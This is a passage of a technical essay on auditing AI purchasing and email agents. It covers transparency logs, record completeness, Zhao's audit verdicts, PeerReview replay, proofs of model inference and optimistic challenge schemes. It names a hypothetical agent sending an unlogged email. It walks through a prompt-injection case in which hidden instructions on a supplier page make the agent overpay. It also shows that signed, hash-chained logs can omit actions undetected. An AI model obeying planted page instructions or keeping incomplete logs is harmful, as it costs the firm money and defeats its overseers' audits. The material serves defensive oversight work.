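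Certificate logs work for two reasons that don't apply to the purchasing agent's orders. First, certificate authorities have a strong reason to log, since browsers may reject a certificate without a timestamp, but no marketplace loses a sale because an order is unlogged. Second, certificates are public, so anyone can search them for suspicious ones, while orders for pumps are confidential. If the marketplaces encrypt their receipts, as in Figuera's Sello, outsiders can check that the log is consistent but not whether an order looks wrong.

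The IETF's Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) working group is standardising a more general version, with logs for signed statements of many kinds. The issuer signs a statement, and the log checks it against an admission policy, adds it and returns a proof of inclusion. SCITT calls this proof a "receipt", but it shows that the statement is in the log, not that a marketplace received an order. When Figuera surveyed the field in May 2026, none of the group's drafts covered agents' calls to outside tools. The existing work dealt mainly with supply chains, and one individual proposal covered records of financial trading.

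### What a public blockchain adds

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together under a rule for agreeing on the order of entries, so no single operator can show the firm one version and B another. The parties also don't have to agree beforehand on whose log to trust, which Bindschaedler and colleagues regard as a blockchain's main advantage. They acknowledge that if the parties can agree, a transparency log or a timestamp service may be cheaper and simpler.

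Their system keeps the events off the blockchain. For each batch $t$ it computes a Merkle root $M_t$, combines it with the value for the previous batch, and posts only the result:

$$R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1}).$$

If someone removes a whole batch, the next value no longer fits. If the operator posts two values for the same batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. In the tests, this exposed forged versions of the log at all ten positions, while the chain and the Merkle trees alone exposed none.

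The cost of recording events depends mostly on the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation on a test network and estimated that recording 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $6,885 on Ethereum but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At those rates, posting each of the agent's six orders separately would cost about $41 on Ethereum and just over one cent on the cheaper network.

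The blockchain leaves several problems unsolved. The operator could still equivocate by giving the firm and B the addresses of two different ledger entries, each with a flawless history. The firm could prevent this by putting the correct address in its grant, which both marketplaces see. The operator could also delay posting a batch while it decides what to put in it. The blockchain holds only a hash, so the firm needs to get the orders from somewhere else. If every copy of the orders is gone, the hash proves that a record existed but not what it contained.

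A blockchain also can't determine whether information is truthful, as Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) accept in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, although they favour blockchains as a shared layer for agent networks. If the operator enters order 4 as 1,000 euros before posting the batch, thousands of computers will preserve the wrong price. If the operator leaves order 4 out, they will preserve a log of five orders. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because their system can protect only the events that reach it.

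### Records that nobody wrote

A record can go missing without bad intent. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but its log contains neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that in 19 of 28 runs with one model, SWE-agent had rejected replies for this or a similar reason without recording them, although the logs looked complete.

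Reading a log more carefully is not a reliable way to detect alterations. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs and asked people and language models to spot the altered copies. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies. Two of the models flagged 49% each. A third flagged 85%, but it also flagged 42% of the unaltered logs.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, approaches the problem from the other end and asks what evidence someone would need to conclude that nothing is missing. Before anyone opens the records, a claim about an agent has to specify four things:

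- the policy the agent is supposed to follow, including the version;
- the actions and the period the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them;
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action followed a policy. The claim is CONTRADICTED if the records establish that at least one action broke the policy. It is SUPPORTED if the evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is UNDECIDABLE, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

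### The March emails

Zhao gives the example of a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. Zhao made up the records for teaching and did not run an agent. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". An auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with policy P-7, version 3.

P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a grant specifying the recipient and the hash of the attachment before the agent sends the email. One grant can cover several documents for the same recipient. The claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it excludes emails without attachments.

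The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server records grants of authority, and a mail gateway records every email that leaves the firm. Together, these three records should settle the question. Zhao then changes which evidence is available.

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's settings, which include an approval step but also let the agent email any address. The settings don't show which emails the agent sent, so the March claim is UNDECIDABLE.

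In state B, all three records agree about one email from 4 March. The server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway delivered it a second later. The recipient and the attachment's hash are the same in all three records. This email complied with P-7, but the claim covers every email in March, so one compliant email isn't enough to support it.

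State C concerns an email to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, under the account of a user named Alvarez. The gateway delivered the email, but the server has no grant that covers it. The server's log is complete for the period in which someone could have issued one, so the claim is CONTRADICTED.

Alvarez may well have clicked "yes", but the agent's own interface wrote that confirmation, so the evidence of approval comes from the party under audit. P-7 requires a grant from the authorisation server, which keeps its own record of who approved which recipient and which attachment. An IETF draft that Zhao cites likewise states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The verdict shows only that the agent broke P-7, not what Alvarez understood or intended, or who is legally responsible.

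In state D, the agent's log has no grant number for another email, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. A grant may have existed, so the verdict for this email is UNDECIDABLE. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failing.

A record can also contain too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between logs that mention an action and logs with enough detail to reconstruct it. A log that lists a database query but not what the agent asked for or received only mentions the action. For the purchasing agent, the entry "placed an order with marketplace A" would have the same problem without the price.

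In state E, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have bypassed its log when sending the fourth, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. The server has no grant for the fourth email, but the auditor can't call it a violation by the agent without knowing who sent it. A gateway that recorded which program sent each email would show whether the agent sent the fourth.

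### Why the missing evidence matters

Zhao derives three conditions from one argument about possible histories. Write $r(w)$ for the records that a history $w$ leaves behind. Suppose

$$r(w_1) = r(w_2),$$

and the claim is true in $w_1$ but false in $w_2$. The auditor sees the same records either way and has to give the same verdict. SUPPORTED would be wrong in $w_2$ and CONTRADICTED would be wrong in $w_1$, which leaves UNDECIDABLE.

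The **coverage** condition requires evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation, usually a record that the audited party doesn't write. Suppose the auditor has only the agent's log, which shows two properly approved emails. The log would look the same if the agent had also sent a third email without approval and left it out, so the claim that the agent sent only approved emails can never be SUPPORTED on that log alone.

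The **authorisation** condition requires an independent record that a person approved the details that matter, here the recipient and the attachment. If only the agent recorded the approval, the same records could exist even if nobody approved anything. An independent record that Alvarez approved "an email" is also not enough if it doesn't show which one, because Alvarez could have approved a different email.

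The condition of **completeness beyond integrity** applies to logs with signatures and hash chains. If an agent sends an email but never submits it to the log, every signature and link remains valid. An outside party that holds the latest hash cannot use it to detect the omission, because the hash was computed from the incomplete log. The log again looks the same whether or not the agent sent the email.

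Disproving a claim takes much less evidence than confirming it. If an independent gateway recorded the agent sending an email, and a complete grant log contains no grant for it, then the claim that all the agent's emails were authorized is false in every history that fits those records, no matter how many other emails are missing.

The same difference applies to the purchasing agent's monthly limit of 20,000 euros. In Zhao's terms, the claim that the agent stayed within the limit is CONTRADICTED if the receipts total 23,000 euros, but UNDECIDABLE if they total 18,000.

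The proofs depend on assumptions that are less likely to hold between companies. Zhao assumes that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and counts a server and a gateway run by other teams in the same firm as independent. That may satisfy the firm's own auditors, but a customer who distrusts the whole firm would have three records that all come from it. Zhao also assumes that the audited party omits actions but never invents them, although the harness in Dai and colleagues' experiment did both when told to. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Zhao has not tested the method on real cases.

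### Finding every matching entry

Even if both marketplaces publish every receipt, the firm may not get them all. Suppose it asks a transparency log for all receipts under its agent's token and receives five, each with a valid inclusion proof. The log may contain a sixth that it did not return. Its tree stores receipts in order of arrival, not by token, so a proof that one receipt is in the log does not show whether there are others for the same token.

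Figuera identifies three ways this can happen. The log's operator may withhold a receipt, the log's search index may not cover the receipt, or the firm may be searching the wrong log. Incomplete indexing is a practical problem even with honest operators, because Sigstore Rekor, the public log Sello uses, doesn't index the field Sello searches by.

He suggests three remedies. The simplest for the firm is for the log to sign a statement that these five receipts are all the matches among its first $N$ entries. The signature doesn't prove that the list is complete, but if B later produces a sixth receipt with an inclusion proof for a position below $N$, the firm can show that the statement was false. A SCITT draft on querying logs moves toward this, though Sello doesn't yet include it.

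The firm could instead download the entire log, check that it produces the root the witnesses signed, and search it on its own computers. This exposes anything the log's operator tried to withhold. But the download is large, since 100 million receipts at Sello's 467 bytes each come to about 47 gigabytes.

Finally, Figuera suggests having the marketplaces send each receipt to several logs and searching all of them. A receipt then stays hidden only if every log withholds it. None of these remedies can recover a receipt that a marketplace never submitted.

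### Numbering and reconciliation

Sequence numbers can reveal some missing records. Suppose the agent numbers all the firm's orders in one series and signs each number together with its order, and the marketplaces copy the numbers into their receipts. Marketplace A's receipts have the numbers 1, 3 and 5, and marketplace B's have 2, 4 and 6. If the receipt for order 4 is missing, the firm sees a gap between 3 and 5.

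If order 6 is missing, the numbering shows no gap because no order follows it. The operator would therefore have to sign a month-end statement giving the last order number. The operator also controls the agent's key, so it could place an order with no number or use the same number at both marketplaces. The marketplaces can refuse unnumbered orders, but only someone with receipts from both can notice a duplicate number.

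Reconciliation means comparing records from parties with different interests. The firm checks the operator's report against statements from the marketplaces and its payment provider, and looks for orders that appear in one record but not another. It has to compare them in both directions, because an order that only the operator reports may be invented.

Dai and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for this approach. Outside the harness, they kept a second record of everything that passed between the harness and the model, and of the programs the harness ran, and compared it with the harness's own log. The comparison exposed all 28 false logs that had passed the hash-chain check. In a later test with rules fixed beforehand, it detected 64 of 66 alterations. The check for invented entries raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

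Those tests covered programming tasks of at most seven minutes, and they assumed that whoever ran the second record was honest. If the operator runs it, the firm must again trust the operator. The company that supplies the language model may be a better source because it keeps its own copies of the calls. In the test, all 708 matched the second record exactly.

The table compares the remedies for four omissions. In the last one, the agent has bought from a marketplace, C, that the firm doesn't know about.

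| Remedy | Operator leaves order 4 out of its report | Log withholds the receipt for order 4 | B never issues a receipt for order 6 | Agent buys from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed exhaustive answer | No | Only if the receipt turns up elsewhere | No | No |
| Full download | No | Yes | No | No |
| Several logs | No | Yes, unless all of them withhold it | No | No |
| Sequence numbers | Yes, once the firm sees order 5 | Yes, once the firm sees order 5 | Only with a later order or an honest final count | Only if the order uses the same series |
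| Reconciliation | Yes, from B's statement | Yes, from B's statement | Yes, from the payment provider's statement | Yes, if the firm's payment provider paid |

Reconciliation is the best place for the firm to start, because it needs no new technology and is the only remedy in the table that can reveal an order from C outside the agent's numbering. The payment provider's statement is particularly useful because the provider has no stake in whether the agent kept to its limit. If the provider also refused to pay for orders without a logged receipt, the marketplaces would have the same kind of reason to log receipts that certificate authorities already have to log certificates.

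An order on credit won't appear on the payment provider's statement, but C will eventually send an invoice. If the agent emails a confidential price list to a competitor, the firm won't receive an invoice, so it needs a mail gateway that the operator doesn't control to detect the email.

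## Checking a decision by doing it again

Suppose the firm has a complete and unaltered record of what the operator's gateway received and sent, and wants to know whether the gateway should have let through the orders it did. The firm can repeat the decisions by feeding the recorded inputs to its own copy of the gateway's program and comparing the results with the recorded ones. PeerReview, the logging system that Haeberlen and colleagues built, develops this idea into a general method for computers with different owners.

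### How PeerReview works

Each computer has several witnesses, which are other computers that check its log. The witnesses also have a reference program, a copy of the software that the computer should be running. The method has five parts:

1. Each computer enters every message it sends or receives in a hash chain. It attaches its latest link, signed, to each message it sends, and the recipient returns a signed link of its own. Each side then holds proof that the other logged the message. An entry for an incoming message must include the sender's signature, so a computer can't invent one.
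2. Recipients forward these signed links to the sender's witnesses. From time to time, a witness asks the sender for the part of its log between the earliest and latest links. A computer that keeps two versions of its log can't produce a single chain that contains every link it has signed.
3. The witness loads a saved snapshot of the computer's state into the reference program, feeds in the logged inputs, and compares the program's outputs with the logged ones.
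4. If a computer fails to hand over its log or acknowledge a message, whoever is waiting sends a challenge to its witnesses, who pass it on.
5. Any other computer can fetch the evidence from the witnesses. It doesn't have to believe them, because it can check the signatures and repeat the replay itself.

Take the server from the earlier storage example, which has 10 units but grants 5 and then 8. The outcome depends on what it does next:

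| What the server does | What its witnesses find | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Logs both grants in one chain | With 5 units left, the reference program keeps the request for 8 waiting, but the log contains a grant | Exposed |
| Keeps a separate log for each client | No single chain contains both signed links | Exposed |
| Refuses to hand over its log | The challenge goes unanswered | Suspected |

A computer is permanently **exposed** once somebody holds proof of its misbehaviour that any third party can verify. It is **suspected** only while a challenge to it remains unanswered. PeerReview needs this weaker status because a refusal to answer looks the same as a broken connection. Honest computers can stop dealing with a suspected one until it answers, so a computer that stays silent can be cut off even without proof of misbehaviour.

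PeerReview never exposes an honest computer or suspects one forever. If a fault affects an honest computer, PeerReview eventually exposes or permanently suspects at least one of the faulty computers involved. That computer may have only passed on the effects of a fault that began on another.

### Three test systems

Haeberlen and colleagues added PeerReview to a network file system, a peer-to-peer email service called ePOST, and a video service whose viewers forward the stream to one another.

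| System | Test | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| File system | Four servers with two witnesses each | Throughput fell to about a third; the average time for an empty request rose from 0.078 to 1.624 ms |
| ePOST | Replay of one day's messages from 25 users | With five witnesses, traffic per computer rose from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second; each log grew by 14.4 MB an hour |
| Video | 100 viewers with two witnesses each | Each log grew by 147 MB an hour, of which 135 MB was video that viewers could soon delete |

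The drop in the file servers' throughput is expected, because each server did its own work and also replayed the work of two others. When requests came in short bursts, the servers could postpone the replays and run at almost full speed. Most of the delay per request came from the signatures. A delay of 1.5 milliseconds matters on a fast local network, but not for a pump order.

The tests also included deliberate faults. Three ePOST computers falsely claimed that a stored item didn't exist, and PeerReview exposed them after their first false answer. A viewer who refused to forward any video soon stopped receiving it. Another forwarded video only when challenged and ended up sending more data than an honest viewer.

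### How many witnesses are enough

A system is certain to catch every fault that affects an honest computer only if each computer has so many witnesses that they can't all be faulty. If up to 10% of $N$ computers are faulty, each needs $0.1N$ witnesses. The witnesses of different computers must also exchange signed links, and this traffic grows with the square of the number of witnesses. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that an ePOST computer with an upload speed of 512 kilobits per second could support 13 witnesses, which limits the system to about 130 computers. A system of 1,000 would need 100 witnesses per computer and about 59 times as much of this traffic. Full detection therefore works only for systems of up to a few hundred computers.

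Accepting a small chance of failure makes the method much cheaper. If 10% of computers are faulty and each computer has three witnesses chosen at random from a large group, the chance that all three are faulty is

$$0.1^3 = 0.001,$$

or 1 in 1,000. That is for one computer. In a system of 1,000 computers, the chance that at least one has only faulty witnesses is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

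Haeberlen and colleagues therefore start from the risk $P_f$ that they are willing to accept for the whole system. With a share $\varphi$ of faulty computers, the number of witnesses for each is

$$\psi = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(1 - (1 - P_f)^{1/N}\right)}{\ln \varphi} \right\rceil.$$

For a risk of one in a million, this gives 9 witnesses in a system of 1,000 computers and 10 in a system of 10,000. By the paper's estimate, ePOST could grow to more than 10,000 computers if the computers also forward only a random sample of the signed links.

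The calculation holds only if nobody can influence the choice of witnesses. If one company registers enough identities to control half the group, the chance that it controls all three witnesses rises to 1 in 8. If the operator can pick its own witnesses, the calculation no longer applies.

The purchasing agent deals with too few parties for a random choice of witnesses to help much. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that in such settings customers can be witnesses for the services they use. The firm is a good witness for the operator because it loses money if the operator cheats. It is also a better choice than marketplace A, because a witness reads the log, which would show A what the agent pays at marketplace B.

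### Why a language model breaks the replay

PeerReview's main assumption is that correct behaviour is deterministic, meaning the same starting state and inputs always lead to the same outputs. Otherwise, a mismatch would prove nothing, because an honest computer could also produce one.

Programmers can make many ordinary programs deterministic. If a program uses random numbers, they can log the seed value from which it generates them. If it depends on the time, they can log the time of each event. To make the file system deterministic, Haeberlen and colleagues had to change 467 lines of the Linux kernel.

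A language model is harder to make deterministic. It writes text in small pieces called tokens (unrelated to the access tokens of earlier sections). For each position, it calculates a score for every possible token, then picks the highest-scoring one or draws one at random. A logged seed makes the draw repeatable, but rounding can still make the scores vary between runs.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most models, keep more digits but have the same problem. They add many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the chip, the software, and which other requests the chip is handling.

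The differences are tiny, but if suppliers S17 and S22 have nearly equal scores, one can decide which supplier the model names. Every later token then builds on that choice, so an honest operator and an honest witness could end up with orders to different suppliers.

This obstacle may be more practical than fundamental. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that the apparent randomness comes from rounding decisions that a checker can reproduce by simulating the GPU in software.

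PeerReview also allows a simpler solution. Its users decide which parts of a system the witnesses replay, so they can leave out the model and treat its proposed order as a logged input, like a message from outside. The witnesses then check everything the gateway did with the proposal, but not how the model arrived at it.

### Three questions about one order

When someone claims to have "verified" an agent's decision, they may have answered any of these questions:

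- Did the gateway apply the permission rule correctly?
- Did the model that the operator named produce this order?
- Was the order a sensible use of the firm's authority?

The permission rule is easy to check, because it consists of comparisons and additions:

$$\text{verdict} = f(\text{grant},\ \text{order},\ \text{total so far},\ \text{time},\ \text{version of the rule}).$$

The agent places its sixth order, for 3,000 euros, after it has already spent its full monthly limit of 20,000 euros. If the gateway recorded these inputs and allowed the order, anyone who repeats the calculation will see the mistake. The same check works for a marketplace's admission rule if the owner publishes the rule and its inputs.

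Repeating the calculation doesn't show that the inputs were true. If the gateway recorded a false total of 16,000 euros, the order appears to fit and the recomputed verdict matches. To discover the error, the firm has to compare the total with receipts from both marketplaces.

The record also has to show the sequence of events. Suppose the total is 16,000 euros and two orders for 4,000 arrive together. The gateway should approve whichever it handles first and refuse the other, so a checker who doesn't know the sequence can't tell whether it refused the right one.

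Finally, everyone has to use the same program. Haeberlen and colleagues point out that when computers run different implementations of one protocol, replay reveals where their behavior differs. This helps find bugs, but it means that a mismatch may occur without any misconduct, as with the two ways of checking times in Nelson's draft.

The question about the model matters to the firm for two reasons. The operator might charge for an expensive model and run a cheaper one. It might also show the checking software the instructions that the firm approved but give the model different ones, which Nelson's protocol can't prevent on its own. There are four main ways to check what the model did.

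### Two runs and a referee

The firm could have two companies run the same model on the same input. If their answers differ, it can find out who is wrong without running the whole model itself by using refereed delegation, a method Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published in 2013. Two runs that start the same and end differently must diverge at some step. The firm, acting as referee, compares hashes of the two runs at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the divergence came later; otherwise it came earlier. Each comparison halves the number of steps left to search, so a million steps take about 20 comparisons. The referee then repeats only the step where the runs diverged to see which company got it wrong.

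Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted this to neural networks. Suppose one company's model orders from S17 and the other's from S22. The search might go as follows:

1. The companies send hashes of their work after each token, and the referee finds that the first difference is at token 212.
2. They send hashes for every operation that went into token 212, such as each matrix multiplication. The first difference is at operation 640.
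3. The referee checks whether both companies used the operation and the inputs that the model prescribes. If they did and only the results differ, the referee repeats that one operation.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power that running the model takes, so the firm could act as referee itself. The result is correct if at least one of the companies is honest. If both give the same wrong answer, no dispute arises and the firm accepts that answer.

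Verde includes a software library that performs additions in the same order on every GPU to rule out innocent differences. On the 80 GB version of Nvidia's A100 chip, the library made a model with 8 billion parameters take 98% longer to answer. Because two companies run the model, the total GPU time is about four times that of one ordinary run. The library supports only one number format and one GPU at a time, so it can't handle the largest models. Both companies also need the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and both see the firm's prompt.

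### Proofs of inference

A single company can use a cryptographic proof to show that it ran the model correctly. It publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the model with those weights produces that answer from the given prompt. If the proof is *zero-knowledge*, it reveals nothing about the weights.

In 2025 Arun and colleagues estimated that such proofs take at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. That overhead has since fallen sharply. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) used one GPU to prove the output of a model with 32 billion parameters. For 4,096 tokens of prompt and answer, the proof took 92.5 seconds, about 50 times as long as running the model, and cost 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Checking the proof took 19 seconds on one processor core.

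A six-cent proof is a negligible expense on a 4,000-euro order, although an agent that calls its model 20 times per order would need $1.28 worth of proofs. For the trading bots that Kroehl mentions, whose average transaction is about 30 cents, a single proof would cost a fifth of the amount traded.

Solberg's proof has other drawbacks. It is 135 MiB. It also isn't zero-knowledge, so a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. The proof covers a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and the company has to serve that version to customers. On a standard text, the whole-number version had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two other models scored within 2 percentage points of the originals in tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

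Solberg describes FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic that hides the model's weights. It handles a model with 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion, and its proofs are about 19 MB. But it was measured on only 1,024 tokens at a time, and by default each proof covers a single token. It also can't show that an answer is complete, because an answer that was cut off looks the same as one that was short to begin with.

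The start-up Attestable reports a speed of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, similar to Solberg's, which works out at about 44. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists Attestable's figure and notes that it comes from a company blog post that was not peer reviewed. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company calls its benchmarks alpha results.

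A proof of this kind would close the gap in Nelson's protocol if the firm could check that the prompt covered by the proof contained the instructions it had signed. The firm should also help determine the random seed. Otherwise, the operator could rerun the model with new seeds until it named the supplier that pays a commission. Solberg's design derives the seed from a value the customer supplies.

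Many operators rent a model from an AI company and never see the weights. In that case only the AI company can produce the proof, and the operator has to pass it on.

### Statistical checks and secure hardware

Statistical checks need far less computation. A model produces intermediate values called activations as it runs, and a different model or a changed prompt will usually produce different ones. *TOPLOC* condenses the activations into a fingerprint of 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens, or about 26 kilobytes for an answer of 3,200 tokens. A checker that has the model recomputes the activations, which takes much less time than producing the answer, and compares them with the fingerprint, allowing for small rounding differences. In the tests, the method detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

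*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses random samples instead. The company commits to all the model's activations in a Merkle tree, then reveals a few that the checker selects, together with the weights that connect them. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check 12.4 milliseconds. An older zero-knowledge system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to produce a proof for the same model, but its proof was smaller, at 183 kB compared with about 3.4 MB.

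Both methods assume that cheating leaves a visible difference in the activations. Good test results support this for the kinds of cheating the researchers tried, but someone who knows the check might still be able to design a substitute model that passes it.

With secure hardware, nobody repeats the computation. The chip runs the model in a protected area and signs a statement identifying the software it loaded. The firm checks the signature and compares the software's hash with the one it expects. This is called **attestation**. Xia and colleagues describe it as fast, though the protected area can slow down large models. Secure hardware can also hide the prompt and the weights from the company that owns the machine.

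Attestation moves trust to other parties. The firm has to trust that the chip maker designed the protection well and keeps its signing keys safe. It also has to trust whoever holds the machine, because someone who can open the case can attempt attacks that are impossible over a network. If the operator owns the machine, the firm still depends partly on the party it wants to check.

| Method | Cost | What the firm must trust | What others learn |
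|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs and a referee | About 4 times an ordinary run for an 8-billion-parameter model | At least one of the two companies | Both companies need the weights and the prompt |
| Proof of inference | About 50 times an ordinary run for a 32-billion-parameter model | The cryptography, and that the commitment is to the right model | The checker sees the prompt and the answer, and also learns something about the weights unless the proof is zero-knowledge |
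| Statistical check | Milliseconds to less than an ordinary run | That cheating leaves a detectable difference | The checker needs the prompt and either the weights or a sample of them |
| Secure hardware | Close to an ordinary run in favourable cases | The chip maker and the machine's custodian | The checker learns which software ran; prompt and weights can stay hidden |

If the purchasing agent's operator uses a model with public weights, a statistical check on a random sample of orders is probably the best value. For a secret model, the realistic choices are secure hardware or a zero-knowledge proof from the model's owner.

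### Accepting a claim unless somebody objects

Checking every decision can be wasteful if most are honest. Optimistic rollups, which process transactions away from a blockchain and post the results to it, let a posted result stand unless somebody recomputes it and objects within a fixed period. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that a dispute then becomes a search for the first instruction at which two runs differ. This works because rollup programs are deterministic down to the last bit.

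Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, applied the rule to neural networks without requiring identical results:

1. The model's owner publishes commitments to the weights and the structure of the model. It also publishes how much the result of each operation normally varies between different GPUs.
2. A company runs the model, posts a hash of the model, input and output, and puts down a deposit.
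3. During the challenge period, anyone can run the model again. If nobody objects, the company receives its payment and the result becomes final.
4. If a challenger's result differs by more than the normal variation, the two sides narrow the dispute to a single operation. Either a calculation of the largest possible rounding error or the vote of a small committee decides it, and the loser forfeits money.

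The settings that TAO requires slowed ordinary runs of an 8-billion-parameter model by 0.3%. Across four models, the challenger needed between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of one run to narrow down a dispute, in addition to the run that revealed the difference. Yao and colleagues also tried to change results while staying within the permitted variation. They never succeeded against the committee's limits, but up to 2.4% of their attempts on the language model succeeded under the looser limit set by the largest possible rounding error. The committee is reliable only if most of its members are honest.

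The optimistic rule works only if checkers can get the data. If the operator posts just a hash of its inputs, nobody else can repeat the decision, and a false result becomes final when the challenge period ends. Rollups therefore publish their transaction data. The purchasing agent's orders are confidential, so the operator should send the data to the firm and keep it from competitors. The challenge period should start only when the firm has received all the data.

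At least one honest checker must also redo the work and object in time. If nobody objects, that may only mean that nobody checked. Checkers earn a reward when they catch a cheat, but if everyone is honest, they pay for computing power and earn nothing. Yao and colleagues therefore add random audits, which users pay for through their fees.

The penalty can be calculated in the same way as for the operator's commission. If a company saves 8 cents per run by substituting a smaller model, and audits and challenges together catch 5% of such runs, the penalty for each one caught must exceed $1.60.

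Silence also carries a heavier penalty under this rule than in PeerReview. A computer that doesn't answer a PeerReview challenge is only suspected and can clear itself later, while a party that misses a deadline in TAO loses that round of the dispute. This prevents endless delay, but an honest company can lose because its connection failed, so the deadlines should be long enough to allow for ordinary breakdowns.

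The optimistic approach suits the firm well for the permission rule, because the firm has a strong reason to check and can recompute every verdict in a fraction of a second. It could agree with the operator and the marketplaces that an order becomes final after 24 hours unless the firm shows that the order broke the grant. That works for an order of pumps that haven't shipped, but not for an action that nobody can undo.

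### A correct computation of a bad order

Suppose S17's product page contains hidden instructions for purchasing agents to ignore cheaper offers. The agent reads the page and orders six pumps at 800 euros each, although S22 sells the same pump for 600, so the firm overpays by 1,200 euros. The order comes to 4,800 euros and S17 is an approved supplier, so the gateway correctly allows it. A proof of inference would also succeed, confirming that the named model produced exactly this order from the firm's instructions and S17's page.

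Running the model again wouldn't help, because it would read the same page and probably make the same choice. If the second run chose S22 instead, that wouldn't prove misconduct, because a model run honestly can choose differently with a different random seed.

The firm can turn part of what it means by a sensible purchase into a rule. For example, it could require the agent to collect prices from three approved suppliers and either choose the lowest or refer the order to an employee. Anyone with the three offers could then check whether the agent complied. Similarly, Haeberlen and colleagues point out that PeerReview can expose members of a storage network who contribute nothing, once the rules set a minimum contribution.

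Such a rule would have caught the overpriced pumps, but it would also hold up an order for a more expensive pump that arrives tomorrow when the workshop is idle. The employee who receives that order then has to decide whether the faster delivery is worth the extra money.

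## Auditing whoever owns the gate

So far the firm has checked its own agent and the company that runs it, but marketplace owners can break rules too. Suppose the jointly owned marketplace refuses a pump supplier, S40, that undercuts one of the owners' companies. The marketplace writes in its refusal letter that S40 has too little insurance. That may be true, but S40 can't see whether the marketplace held other suppliers to the same standard. The firm also has a stake, because it pays more for pumps if the cheapest supplier can't get in.

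Kroehl asks how people who distrust the owner of a gate can check how it uses its power to admit and exclude, and he calls this general question the boundary-accountability problem. He would leave that power with the owner. He is mainly thinking of consortia of equal, mutually suspicious members, each of whom wants to know that the marketplace applies the charter they all agreed to.

### Why nobody can simply certify the answer

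The members could ask someone to certify that the marketplace follows its rules. Kroehl rejects giving this job to a named person or a single running service, because people leave and governments can seize a service or shut it down. The same reasons count against a central provider. A single blockchain can't be relied on for years either, because it can halt, censor entries or split into two versions.

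Kroehl proposes to replace the certifier with measurable conditions, such as enough independent companies relying on the marketplace's rules. But somebody has to count the companies and decide whether two subsidiaries of one group count once or twice. If only that party can see the data, everyone else has to accept its count, and it becomes the new authority. Kroehl calls this the oracle problem, after the blockchain term for whoever supplies outside facts to a program that can't access them.

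Kroehl's answer is to publish both the data and the formula so that anyone can repeat the count. In a blog post, he compares this with video replay in sport, where the referee still makes the call but viewers can check it against the footage. Optimistic rollups rely on the same kind of check.

### The Combined Evidence Protocol

The protocol tests five conditions about the relying parties, by which Kroehl means the operators that depend on the boundary. Anyone who wants to check the result goes through these steps:

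1. Read the published entry from any of the blockchains that hold it. It contains a Merkle root, an address for the data and a date, $t_0$.
2. Download the data and confirm that they produce the same root.
3. Find any vetoes and keep those from parties that pass the Sybil filter, which is meant to remove identities that one party created to look like many.
4. Make a list, $Q$, of the relying parties that are active, have at least a minimum trust score and pass the same filter.
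5. Group them into clusters. Two parties go into the same cluster if largely the same parties have endorsed them. A chain of such overlaps also puts everyone along it into one cluster.
6. Add up the voting weights $w$ of all the parties in $Q$ to get the total, $W$.
7. Test the five conditions. The result is positive only if all five hold.

| Condition | Formula | Test network | Production target |
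|---|---|---:|---:|
| Enough time has passed, with no valid veto | $t - t_0 \ge T$ | 31 days | 31 days |
| There are enough relying parties | $\lvert Q \rvert \ge N$ | 11 | 101 |
| They form enough clusters | clusters $\ge K$ | 3 | 4 |
| No single party has too much weight | $\max w(\text{party})/W \le X$ | 10% | 10% |
| No single cluster has too much weight | $\max w(\text{cluster})/W \le Y$ | "≥ 34%" | 33% |

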